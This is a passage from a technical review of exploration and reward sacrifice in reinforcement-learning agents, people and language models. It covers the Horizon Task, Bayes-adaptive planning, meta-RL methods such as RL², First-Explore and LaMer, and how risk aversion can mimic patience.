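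*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind in a small grid of rooms, one of which contained a noisy television. One agent combined PPO with a novelty bonus, and the other, SGCRL, learned to reach a goal without such a bonus. The agent with the bonus spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the television room as SGCRL did. It also visited 91 per cent of the possible states, against 36 per cent for SGCRL, but this does not necessarily mean it explored better, because the television had added many useless states. The television lowered the success rate by about 11 per cent for the agent with the bonus and by about 8 per cent for SGCRL.

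A curiosity reward based on information gain can keep the agent away from the television. Information gain is the amount by which an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how the world works, measured as a fall in entropy. The outcomes of a fair coin and the unknown arm both have an entropy of 0.69, because the agent gives each a 50% chance of coming up 1. But pulling the unknown arm reduces the agent's uncertainty about the arm by 0.19 on average, while tossing a coin it knows to be fair does not reduce its uncertainty about the coin.

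*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, places a source of random noise next to the agent's starting point in a grid. Two agents that seek high-entropy observations stop exploring and keep watching the noise. An agent that seeks information gain ignores the noise and explores the grid. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes another remedy, which is to reward the agent for improvements in its predictions. The agent then gets no reward for watching noise, because noise never becomes more predictable.

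These remedies make curiosity more efficient, but they don't make it depend on later reward. The agents in *AIXIjs* are "knowledge-seeking agents", which maximise information instead of reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that such agents don't have to balance exploration against exploitation, the use of what they already know to collect reward. A knowledge-seeking agent would give up any amount of reward to learn something. Because it maximises the information it receives over its whole lifetime, it may also accept learning less now to learn more later. Like the maximum-entropy agent, it can be far-sighted without caring about future reward.

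An agent's choices can depend on the number of steps left even if its objective doesn't include reward. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (2025) compares a forager that maximises reward with one that maximises information over a fixed budget of steps. At the last step neither has any future gain to plan for, so both plan differently as the budget runs out. An agent that seeks information for its usefulness is distinctive in that it gives up no reward for information when it has no choices left in which to use it.

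### The Horizon Task

Robert Wilson and colleagues built a psychology experiment, the Horizon Task, around that comparison. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the task clearly. People play many short games with two slot machines, each of which gives between 1 and 100 points per play. A machine's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points around an average that stays the same throughout a game. One machine is always better on average, and the players have to find out which.

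The first four plays of every game are compulsory. In the unequal or [1 3] condition, the player has to play one machine once and the other three times, so the machine played once is the more informative choice. In the equal or [2 2] condition, the player has to play each machine twice. The player then has either one free choice or six. What the player learns from the first free choice is useful only in games with six, where it can improve the other five choices.

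The compulsory plays remove a problem that affects most bandit experiments. People play the machines that pay well more often, so they learn more about them. After a few free choices, the less rewarding machine is usually also the less familiar one. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* (Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson, 2017) explains that a person who then picks that machine may be looking for information or choosing carelessly. The main analysis therefore uses only the first free choice.

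The two kinds of exploration come from different conditions:

- Directed exploration is the proportion of [1 3] games in which the player first chooses the more informative machine when six choices remain, minus the same proportion when one remains.
- Random exploration is the proportion of [2 2] games in which the player first chooses the machine with the lower average so far when six choices remain, minus the same proportion when one remains.

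Researchers also fit a formula to the choices. If we leave out any preference for the left or right machine, the probability of choosing the more informative one is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + A) / (√2 σ)))

where ΔR is its average so far minus the other machine's, A is the information bonus in points, and σ is the amount of noise in the decision. The bonus is the price at which the player is indifferent, so a player with A = 3 chooses the informative machine half the time when it has paid 3 points less.

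Suppose the informative machine is 3 points behind and the noise, σ, is 5. A player with no bonus chooses it 40 per cent of the time, and a bonus of 3 raises this to 50 per cent. But doubling the noise to 10, with no bonus, also raises it, to 45 per cent. An experimenter who looked only at games in which the informative machine was behind could therefore mistake noise for curiosity. Games in which it is 3 points ahead help separate the two, because more noise then makes the player choose it less often, while a bonus still makes the player choose it more often.

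### What people do with one choice left

Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, ran the task with 82 students.

| First free choice | One choice left | Six choices left | Effect size (d) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More informative machine, [1 3] games | 51% | 55% | 0.24 | 0.084 |
| Lower-average machine, [2 2] games | 29% | 36% | 0.40 | < 0.001 |

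With one choice left, the students as a group showed almost no preference for information, as expected if they wanted it only to improve later choices. That preference was slightly higher with six choices left, but the increase was not statistically significant, although random choice clearly increased. Individual students differed widely. With one choice left, one chose the informative machine in 19 per cent of games and another in 84 per cent. Some of that spread must be chance, but a student with a strong taste for the uncertain machine would give up points to choose it even when there were no later choices to improve.

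Other experiments give firmer evidence of directed exploration. Feng and colleagues found in 46 people that the fitted information bonus was higher when people had six choices ahead than when they had one (t = 6.53, p < 0.001), as was the noise. Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025) tested 298 younger and older adults in *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*. By their measure, the horizon accounted for 23 per cent of the variance in the bonus. *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* reports a related experiment in which people with more choices ahead much more often chose the options they had seen fewer samples of (r = 0.80). The longer horizon also made people choose the option with the best average less often.

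Phelps and colleagues note that the ideal player in the Horizon Task would have no decision noise and an information bonus of 0 with one choice left and 3 with six. People often have a larger bonus, and they are always noisier. Warren, Wilson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, added games with eleven free choices. Their participants took the lower-value machine in 33 per cent of games with one choice left, 39 per cent with six and 38 per cent with eleven. Participants therefore sacrificed reward in a third of games even when they had no later choices to benefit, and having six choices left raised that rate by only about 6 percentage points. An experimenter who ran only the six-choice games and treated all 39 per cent as exploration for later benefit would overstate such exploration more than sixfold.

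Phelps and colleagues found that older adults had a smaller information bonus than younger adults, both when six choices remained and when only one did. The bonus rose clearly with the longer horizon in both groups. Much of the age difference was in general attitude to the less familiar machine, since older adults' bonus was smaller even when there was nothing to look ahead to. Without the one-choice games, the six-choice result might have suggested that older adults cared less about the choices ahead.

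Directed and random exploration also seem to depend on different processes in the brain. Zajkowski and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to inhibit a region at the front of the brain in 25 people. Under inhibition, participants chose the informative machine less often when six choices remained, but not when one remained, and their random exploration did not change. Warren and colleagues gave 22 people atomoxetine, a drug that raises levels of the brain chemical norepinephrine. The drug reduced random exploration, although the researchers had expected an increase, and did not change directed exploration. Both samples were small, but the results fit the view that noise and information-seeking are separate causes of reward sacrifice.

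A larger study, *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (Witte, Thalmann and Schulz, 2025), tested 236 people and retested 175 of them six weeks later. The Horizon Task's measure of directed exploration had a reliability of only 0.30, where 1 means that people keep exactly the same relative positions. The reliability is low partly because the measure is the difference between two noisy quantities. The measure may show that a group explores, but it is a poor guide to how far-sighted any one person is.

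Witte and colleagues also question what the difference means. In their data, people avoided the uncertain machine when they had one choice left. With six left, they avoided it less but still hardly sought it out. The longer horizon therefore affected their choices by weakening a dislike of uncertainty.

They then checked whether the information was worth having. With the payoffs they had used, playing the less familiar machine first in a long game never changed which machine looked better. With the payoffs from Zajkowski and colleagues' experiment, it did so in 12.5 per cent of such games, and the machine that then looked better was in fact better about three times in four. The players couldn't have known this in advance, so exploring was not necessarily a mistake. Still, the result suggests that people follow a rule of thumb to seek more information in longer games, without working out how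 much reward it will bring. Even a sacrifice that grows with the horizon may therefore come from a habit that usually increases later reward, rather than from calculating that reward.

### Patience and exploration

If people explore for the sake of later reward, those who care more about later reward should explore more. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues designed their study to test this. Besides playing the Horizon Task, their 82 students answered 27 questions about money, such as whether they would prefer $11 today or $30 in a week. One student in four received the money for one of their answers. From the answers, the researchers estimated how steeply each student discounted delayed rewards, using the formula

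V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is the present value of an amount A that arrives after D days, and a larger k means steeper discounting. A student who prefers $55 today to $75 in 61 days, for example, has a k above 0.006.

As predicted, students who discounted more steeply showed less directed exploration (r = −0.30, p = 0.007), while random exploration was unrelated to discounting (r = 0.04). But according to the theory, patient people should seek more information when six choices remain, and patience should make no difference when one remains. Instead, discounting had no correlation with information-seeking when six choices remained (r = −0.01), and steeper discounters chose the informative machine more often when one remained (r = 0.35). Directed exploration is information-seeking with six choices remaining minus information-seeking with one, so the steeper discounters' higher one-choice figure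 was enough to produce the negative correlation.

The researchers suggest that impatient people also take more risks. The less familiar machine is riskier, so this would lead them to choose it more often in both kinds of game. In the longer games, their weaker interest in later reward would lead them to choose it less often, and the two effects would cancel. This is possible, but the study did not measure risk-taking, so it could not check. A simpler reading is that patience had no effect on exploration, and impatient students just preferred the unfamiliar machine.

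The difference in time scale makes the simpler reading plausible. The money questions involved delays of 7 to 186 days, while Feng and colleagues found that people take less than a second over each choice in the Horizon Task. The student who discounted most steeply had a k of about 0.25 a day. By the same formula, that student would value a reward one minute away at 99.98 per cent of its immediate worth, so discounting at this rate could hardly affect a choice in so short a game. Exploration in such a game is therefore also poor evidence of how patient someone is over weeks.

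## Bayes-adaptive agents and agents that learn to explore

The calculation for the four-pull bandit treated the agent's knowledge like its location, as something that changes as it acts. A Bayes-adaptive agent plans this way in every task. Exact planning is possible only in very small problems, but training an agent with memory on many related tasks can produce similar behaviour. Researchers have trained language models this way since late 2025, so a model may explore in a reward-sacrifice test out of a habit learned in training.

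### Knowledge as part of the state

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and rules that give the next state and the reward. Both rules depend only on the present state and action. An agent that does not know the rules can start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each process it might be facing. The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process combines acting and learning in one larger process:

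1. Each state is a pair ⟨s, h⟩, where s is the state of the world and h is the history of everything the agent has observed, done and received.
2. The history determines the agent's beliefs by Bayes' rule, p(M | h) ∝ p(h | M) p(M), where M is a possible process.
3. The reward for an action is its average over the possible processes, weighted by those beliefs. The probability of each next state is an average of the same kind.
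4. After the action, the agent adds what it did and saw to the history, which gives the new pair ⟨s′, h′⟩.

The value of a pair under the best policy is then

V*(⟨s,h⟩) = maxₐ { E[r | s,a,h] + γE[V*(⟨s′,h′⟩)] }

Because the new history h′ appears on the right-hand side, the agent takes into account that it will know more after this action and will choose differently depending on what it finds.

For the four-pull bandit with the known arm at 0.6, the only relevant history is the number of successes and failures on the unknown arm, so this equation reduces to the backward calculation given earlier.

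*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis et al., 2019) distinguishes the horizon of the task from the horizon over which the agent should learn. In one example, an agent searches a grid for a hidden goal. Each run lasts 15 steps, but the goal stays in place for six runs, so what the agent learns in the first run can be useful for 90 steps. If training adds up reward over all six runs, the runs count as a single episode.

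### Splitting the value in two

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, divide the value of a pair into two parts:

Value of information: V_I(⟨s,h⟩) = V*(⟨s,h⟩) − V*(⟨s,h₀⟩)

Value of opportunity: V_O(⟨s,h⟩) = V*(⟨s,h₀⟩)

Here h₀ is the agent's initial beliefs. The value of opportunity is what being in world state s would be worth if the agent had learned nothing, and the value of information is what its experience adds. The two sum to V*.

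In the seed example from the first section, an agent that has planted its seed can expect three coins from the tree, ignoring discounting. It learned nothing by planting, so all three coins count as value of opportunity. In the other example, an agent that has looked under the lid can also expect three coins, but without looking, it would have to choose between the two boxes at random and would average 1.5. Looking therefore has a value of information of 1.5 coins, which is more than the one coin it cost.

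Some actions raise both the value of opportunity and the value of information. Suppose the agent pays a coin for a key that opens a cupboard with two coins inside, and a tag on the key shows which of the two boxes is full. The key adds 2 to the value of opportunity and 1.5 to the value of information. Either gain alone would justify the price, so we can't tell from the purchase which one the agent wanted. Many ordinary actions are like this, because going somewhere new usually changes both where an agent is and what it knows.

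### The caterpillar

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate their framework with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating the weed gives a reward of 21 at every step. Moving between the weed and a nearby bush gives a reward of −5. The bush has a 90% chance of having no food and a 10% chance of giving a reward of 150 at every step. The caterpillar can find out which only by going there and eating. The discount factor is 0.95.

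If the caterpillar stays on the weed for good, its return is 21/(1 − 0.95) = 420. If it goes to the bush, it can stay there if it finds food and otherwise return to the weed. Once it has arrived, this plan is worth

0.1 × 150/(1 − 0.95) + 0.9 × (0 − 5 × 0.95 + 0.95² × 420) = 637

The journey from the weed is therefore worth −5 + 0.95 × 637 = 600, and the caterpillar should go. It gives up 26 at the first step, because it receives −5 instead of 21, and it finds nothing nine times out of ten. It should stay if the discount factor is below about 0.82.

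The journey looks like a clear case of giving up reward for information, but the two formulas do not classify it that way.

| Caterpillar's situation | Total value | Value of opportunity | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the weed, before exploring | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| At the bush, before eating | 637 | 637 | 0 |
| At the bush, after finding food | 3,000 | 637 | 2,363 |
| At the bush, after finding none | 394 | 637 | −243 |

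The journey raises the value of opportunity from 600 to 637 and leaves the value of information at zero, because the value of opportunity already includes what the caterpillar could still learn at the bush. An experimenter who applied the formulas to the journey alone would wrongly call it an investment. The formulas also give information a negative value when the news is bad, as in the last row, even though the caterpillar is better off knowing that the bush is empty.

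A second calculation in the same paper describes a planner that has the right beliefs but ignores the fact that it will learn. Going to the bush and staying there, whatever it finds, is worth only 280 to this planner, so it stays on the weed for 420. The difference between 600 and 420 comes entirely from being able to change plans after eating at the bush. To tell whether a sacrifice is an investment, an experimenter therefore has to ask whether it would still be worthwhile if the agent could not use what it learned, for example because the experimenter had erased it. Planting the seed would still be worthwhile, but the caterpillar's journey and the look under the lid would not.

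We can also use the value of information to tell when an exploration bonus no longer serves its purpose. Lidayan and colleagues gave an agent 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. A bonus for variety in the last ten pulls kept the agent switching between the rewarding lever and the others, even though it had nothing more to learn from them. A bonus based on the number of different levers tried so far made the agent search more widely at first, but still let it settle on the rewarding lever.

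### Why training with memory leads to exploration

An agent can act as though it had calculated these values without calculating any of them. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn within a new one. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) traces the method's development from small recurrent networks to large general-purpose agents. In the versions relevant here, the agent remembers what has happened in the current task while its network weights stay fixed. Training changes the weights between tasks to raise the average return.

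Suppose the training tasks are four-pull bandits like the one above, with success rates for the unknown arm spread evenly between 0 and 1 and hidden from the agent. Among tasks in which the first pull of the unknown arm succeeds, the next pull succeeds two times in three, because tasks with high rates are over-represented in that group. Staying with the arm after a success therefore raises the average return. Once the agent does this, trying the unknown arm first earns slightly more on average than avoiding it, so training favours the exploratory first pull. The mix of training tasks is the prior, and the agent's response to its memory takes the place of Bayes' rule.

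Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on problems for which they could calculate the best policy: ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each 20 steps long. In the bandits, the best policy gives each arm a score called a Gittins index, which includes the value of learning more about that arm, and pulls the arm with the higher score. The trained agents earned almost exactly the same rewards as this policy. Separate training runs began differently but converged on the same behaviour. The researchers could also recover the statistics that the best policy keeps, such as each arm's successes and failures, fairly accurately from the agents' internal states.

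Each bandit in that study was a single 20-pull episode, so the agents only needed to value reward within the episode. The result also describes agents at the end of successful training. Lidayan and colleagues trained an agent on ten-pull bandits in which one arm gave a reward 10 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent. The agent explored too much at first and learned to explore less. Two agents with the same training horizon can therefore differ in how much they explore because one has trained for longer.

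### Exploration without credit for later episodes

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) asked what an agent needs in order to explore without an exploration bonus. They proposed three conditions: an environment that repeats, a memory, and training that credits an action with reward from later episodes. They then removed each condition in turn.

Their agent was a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, which they trained to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. It took the action with the highest estimate. The two environments were a three-armed bandit and Frozen Lake, a grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole and earns more the faster it gets there. The environment stayed the same for a random number of episodes, 30 on average in the main experiments, and then changed.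 All the training data came from random actions.

The scores below are total reward, scaled so that 0 is the average for random actions and 1 is the score of an agent that knows the environment.

| Average episodes before a change | Memory (tokens) | Bandit | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
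| 30 | 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 30 | 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 30 | 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |

Without repetition, the agent did no better than chance in the bandit and slightly worse than chance in the gridworld. Cutting its memory had a similar effect, though the bandit agent still performed adequately until its memory was cut to 32 tokens, when it scored −0.052.

The result was different in the third condition, where Rentschler and Roberts set the discount factor between episodes to 0. In the bandit, this left the agent estimating only the immediate reward from each arm, but its performance did not fall appreciably. In the gridworld, the score dropped from 0.670 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.596 to 0.744) to 0.408 (0.319 to 0.497). The intervals do not overlap, so credit from later episodes did help there, but the agent kept most of its advantage over random actions without it.

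The proposed explanation for the bandit result is pseudo-Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one possibility at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. With the known arm at 0.6 and no experience of the other arm, a Thompson sampler draws a success rate for the unknown arm uniformly between 0 and 1 and tries that arm if the rate is above 0.6, which happens in 40 per cent of trials. The chance of trying the unknown arm falls to 16 per cent after one failure on it, or rises to 64 per cent after one success.

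A Thompson sampler explores most when it is least certain, but it does not look ahead. It tries the unknown arm in 40 per cent of trials whether it has four pulls left or only one, even though information from the last pull is useless. This makes it less efficient than an agent that plans for what it will learn. In the grid search described by Zintgraf and colleagues, the Bayes-optimal agent performed, from the second run onwards, as well as an agent that knew the goal's position, while the Thompson sampler needed six runs to reach that level.

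Thompson sampling relies on random draws, so a network that estimates average rewards should not act like a Thompson sampler. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's estimates vary with small details of the long record it reads, and that this variation has the same effect as random draws. As evidence, they ran the agent many times in the same environment with different random records in its memory. Its choices varied widely between runs at first and became more consistent as it gained experience. They suggest that the mechanism works less well in the gridworld because the model would need to represent the full distribution of possible future rewards, which is harder to learn.

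### Did the agent explore?

The experiments give only weak support for this explanation, because Rentschler and Roberts measured exploration by total reward, and an agent that never gives up any expected reward can also score well. Suppose three arms have success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and an agent always pulls the arm with the highest current estimate. It stays with the first arm if the first pull succeeds and otherwise switches to an untried arm, whose estimate of 1/2 is higher. Its average reward is 0.5 on the first pull, 0.583 on the second and 0.625 on the third. The best of the three arms would give 0.75 on average, so the agent's average reward on the third pull is halfway between those of random choice and full knowledge. The agent does try new arms, but only when they look at least as good as the alternatives.

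The same problem affects the experiments that removed repetition and memory. An agent that only exploits what it happens to find also needs an environment that repeats and a memory of past rewards, so its score would fall to chance in the same experiments.

Before each test, the researchers also filled the agent's memory with the results of random actions. If these came from the environment under test, the agent began with information it had not had to gather and could do well without exploring. If they came from other environments, they contained no information about the current arms, so the agent should have rated all three about equally. Tiny differences in the record could then have determined its first choice. Its choices would vary between runs and become more consistent with experience, as they did in the experiment, even though the agent was only breaking ties and not using Thompson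 sampling.

The gridworld provides more direct evidence because the researchers recorded where the agent went. Over the first three episodes of ten trials, the agent spent 85 per cent of its steps in two squares, the start and one next to it, and much of that time it was walking into walls. The researchers nevertheless describe wide exploration in the early episodes. A clearer test would offer the agent a choice between a familiar arm and an unfamiliar one with a lower estimated reward, as the Horizon Task does.

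Whichever mechanism was at work, an agent whose training gave no weight to later pulls tried different arms and found good ones. An experimenter who inferred a long training horizon from this behavior would have been wrong.

*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example of how an agent can give up reward without a long horizon. Its objective scores a policy by the best of several tries. Suppose one of two arms gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the first arm is the better one with probability 0.75. An agent scored on a single try should always pick the first arm. An agent scored on the better of two tries should pick it only 75 per cent of the time, because trying the same arm twice gains nothing over trying it once. This raises the expected best result from 0.75 to 0.81, but lowers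 the expected reward from each choice from 0.75 to 0.625.

In longer tasks an agent usually cannot try again, so Nishimori and colleagues use the agent's own value estimates to compute the best of several tries. The agent acts only once, but it gives up expected reward on that action as if it could try again. On a set of simplified Atari games, an agent trained this way kept its choices more varied than PPO with an entropy bonus, and scored higher. Some developers of language models train on a similar objective, called pass@k, which rewards a model if any of k answers is right.

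### A long training horizon without exploration

The opposite mistake is also possible. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that agents trained on total reward across a series of episodes often fail to explore when exploring lowers reward at first.

The failure arises because exploration increases reward only if the agent can already use what it finds. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives either 2 on every pull or −2 on every pull, with equal probability. Over ten pulls, an agent that tries the uncertain arm once and then always takes the better arm averages a total of 11.25, against 5 for one that always takes the sure arm. But an untrained agent does not yet know how to use the result of its first pull. If it chooses at random afterwards, it averages 2.25 when it starts with the uncertain arm and 2.75 when it starts with the sure one.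 Training therefore teaches it to avoid the uncertain arm. Once it always does, it never sees a good result from that arm and so cannot learn to exploit one.

Norman and Clune tested three established methods. RL² trains an agent with memory on its total reward, VariBAD adds an explicit estimate of which task the agent is in, and HyperX adds a temporary bonus for novelty. Their own method, First-Explore, trains an exploit policy to maximise reward in its own episode and an explore policy that is rewarded only for helping the exploit policy do better in the next episode. After training, the explore policy runs for a fixed number of episodes and the exploit policy runs for the rest.

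In the bandit, one arm always gave a reward of 0.5. The other arms' rewards averaged 0 across tasks, but the best of them gave much more. In the Dark Treasure Rooms, the agent searched an unseen grid for rewards between −4 and 2, two-thirds of which were negative. In the Ray Maze, it had to reach one of three visible objects, each of which gave 1 with 30 per cent probability and −1 otherwise.

| Average total reward | Bandit, 100 pulls | Dark Treasure Rooms | Ray Maze |
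|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | not compared | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | not compared | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| Random actions | 5.2 | −5.5 | −0.23 |

In four of the five bandit runs, RL² learned to pull only the sure arm and earned exactly 50. In the maze, the RL² and VariBAD agents learned to spin on the spot, which kept them away from every object. When Norman and Clune lowered the sure arm's reward to 0, RL² explored and did well. When no reward in the treasure rooms was negative, the established methods also moved about and collected reward there. Both changes reduced only the reward lost through early exploration; the training horizon stayed the same.

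RL²'s training credited every choice with all the later reward, but an experimenter who saw it take 0.5 a hundred times in a row might well call it myopic. First-Explore's explore policy would look far-sighted by comparison because it accepts large losses to learn something, even though its training credit reaches only as far as the next exploit episode. It gives no weight to its own reward, so it would accept losses of any size. Whether an agent explores therefore does not reveal how long its training horizon was.

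### Language agents with several attempts

Recent work has applied this kind of training to language models. The papers call each attempt at a task an episode, but when training shares reward across attempts, those attempts all belong to one episode in the sense used in reward-sacrifice tests.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called LaMer in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong and read it before trying again. Training credited actions in one attempt with reward from the next, discounted by a factor of 0.6. The researchers compared the result with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary method they tested, which trained the same model on separate attempts.

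| Solved within | LaMer, Minesweeper | GiGPO, Minesweeper | LaMer, online shopping | GiGPO, online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 44.1% | 52.0% | 67.8% | 73.4% |
| 2 attempts | 66.4% | 54.9% | 84.4% | 74.6% |
| 3 attempts | 74.4% | 55.1% | 89.1% | 75.2% |

On Minesweeper, LaMer's success rate was about 8 percentage points below GiGPO's on the first attempt but 19 points above it by the third. With a discount factor of 0.6 between attempts, success is worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, and LaMer averages 0.60 to GiGPO's 0.54. LaMer scores higher at any discount factor above about 0.36. It was therefore doing what its training rewarded, and its weaker first attempts are not evidence of goals that extend beyond that training.

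It is unclear whether LaMer sacrificed success on the first attempt to gain information. Its attempts were more varied than those produced by ordinary training, and varied attempts make it more likely that at least one will succeed, even if the agent learns nothing from the failures. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which the agent can see the whole board, LaMer did slightly better than GiGPO on the first attempt (42.4 against 41.6 per cent) and much better by the third (55.9 against 44.1). There was no hidden layout to discover, so its later gains probably came from correcting mistakes or from trying something different.

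A longer training horizon did not reliably improve the results either. When Jiang and colleagues varied the discount factor applied between attempts, 0.6 gave the best final success rate in Sokoban and online shopping, and 0.9 gave the best in Minesweeper.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, went further and tried to reward only the final attempt. Their method rewards the agent for each attempt's improvement on the one before, so over three attempts the earlier scores cancel out and only the last remains. They conclude that the agent has no incentive to score in the first two. In the experiments, however, they applied a discount factor of 0.6 to later attempts, so the cancellation was incomplete. Ignoring the discount within attempts, a point on the first attempt adds 1 immediately and subtracts only 0.6 later, for a net weight of 0.4.

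The agent's success rate in Sokoban rose from 40.6 per cent on the first attempt to 77.3 per cent by the last. But this measure counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded, so it cannot fall. An agent with an independent 40.6 per cent chance on every attempt would reach 79 per cent after three attempts without learning anything, although retries would help less if some puzzles were much harder than others. Yang and colleagues also trained a version with no credit shared between attempts, which still improved from one attempt to the next but finished with a lower success rate. As in the gridworld, sharing credit helped, but improvement across attempts was not enough to show that an agent had been trained that way.

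Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, tested whether the behaviour carries over to unfamiliar tasks. They trained Qwen3 models on five games, including Wordle, blackjack and Minesweeper, and rewarded the total number of successes over three attempts. They then tested the models on two tasks that were not in the training, mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The 14-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and did far better than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Larger models gained more from the training.

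These language models avoided the failure seen in RL², although Lin and colleagues also trained on total reward. A likely reason is that a language model can already make some use of feedback before this training begins. The model also loses little if its first attempt in these games fails, because it has no sure reward to give up. A reward-sacrifice test offers a sure reward, but a model that has learned to treat early rounds as practice may still give up that reward to find out how the test works.

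## Risk aversion and uncertainty about what comes next

An agent may also give up reward because it prefers a certain reward to a gamble. Even if the agent considers only immediate rewards, this choice looks like patience when the safer option happens to lead to more reward later. If the agent does look ahead, risk aversion can make it seem more or less patient than it is.

### Concave utility

Economists usually describe risk aversion with a utility function u, which converts each payoff into the value the agent places on it. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. If u is concave, each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the one before, so a loss lowers utility by more than an equal gain raises it.

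Suppose one option gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability, and another gives a certain reward of 1.5. The gamble's expected reward is 2. For an agent with the utility function u(x) = √x, the gamble has an expected utility of ½ × √0 + ½ × √4 = 1, and the certain reward has a utility of √1.5, or about 1.22. The agent therefore chooses the certain reward and gives up 0.5 in expected reward.

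Suppose the sure payment also leads to a bonus of 2 at the next step. A risk-neutral agent, which compares only averages, would give up 0.5 for that bonus if its discount factor were above 0.25. An experimenter who assumed risk neutrality would therefore conclude that an agent choosing the sure payment gives some weight to the future. But the square-root agent makes the same choice with a discount factor of 0, which means it ignores the bonus.

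The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure payment that an agent values as much as the gamble. For the square-root agent, the certainty equivalent of this gamble is 1, so the agent would take any sure payment above 1 instead and could give up almost 1 in expected reward on every trial.

Reinforcement-learning researchers often use an exponential utility instead, as in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025). With λ (lambda) for the degree of risk aversion,

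u(x) = (1 − exp(−λx)) / λ

certainty equivalent of X = −(1/λ) ln E[exp(−λX)]

An agent with a negative λ seeks risk. For an agent with λ = 0.5, the gamble between 0 and 4 has a certainty equivalent of 1.13, so the agent also takes the sure 1.5. It would prefer the gamble if λ were below about 0.26.

With exponential utility, the choice also depends on the size of the stakes. An agent with λ = 0.1 takes the gamble between 0 and 4 over a sure 1.5. If the experimenter multiplies every payoff by ten, the same agent takes a sure 15 over a gamble between 0 and 40. The square-root agent takes the sure payment at both scales. Raising the stakes to make a test more compelling can therefore create a sacrifice that was absent at lower stakes.

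Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities, which is different from a dislike of variable payoffs. Suppose the agent knows only that the chance of getting the 4 is between 30 and 70 per cent. A cautious agent might assume the worst and value the gamble at 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so it would take the sure 1.5 even if its utility were not concave. Practice can remove this reason, because the agent learns the true odds, but a risk-averse agent would still take the sure payment after a thousand trials. Either attitude could explain why participants in Witte and colleagues' study avoided the less familiar slot machine when they had one choice left.

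### Risk aversion in language models

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve language models to choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had a stated expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent. They fitted the choices with the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a larger β means more risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Qwen3-8B to about 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B.

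For example, one portfolio might return 10 per cent on average with a standard deviation of 10, and another 18 per cent with a standard deviation of 40. The formula gives the safer one a higher value if β is above about 0.0046. GPT-4o, with a β of about 0.007, would choose the safer one roughly four times in five, giving up 8 percentage points of expected return each time, while Qwen3-8B would usually choose the riskier one. If the safer portfolio also led to a later bonus, GPT-4o would look more far-sighted than Qwen3-8B, even though the models differed only in how they treat risk.

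The models had to answer with a single token, so they might choose differently if they could reason first. The prompt also asked about an "annual financial portfolio", which may have led the models to follow conventional savings advice, and a model could be less cautious in a game played for points. Irrelevant details also affected the choices. Most models favoured one position on the list when the two portfolios were identical, and adding a third, plainly worse portfolio changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two.

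Buchanan and Foster also showed that training can set a model's risk aversion. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which began with a β of about 0.009, towards targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045. On portfolios they had not seen in training, the two versions had fitted values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Two versions of one model can therefore behave differently in a reward-sacrifice test even if training has not changed how they value the future.

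### The same discounting, a later choice

Risk aversion also affects agents that weigh later rewards. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) give an example in which an agent crossing a grid can visit only one of six targets, and the farther targets take longer to reach. The table below uses a discount factor of 0.8, and its last three columns give each target's value to agents with exponential utility and different degrees of risk aversion.

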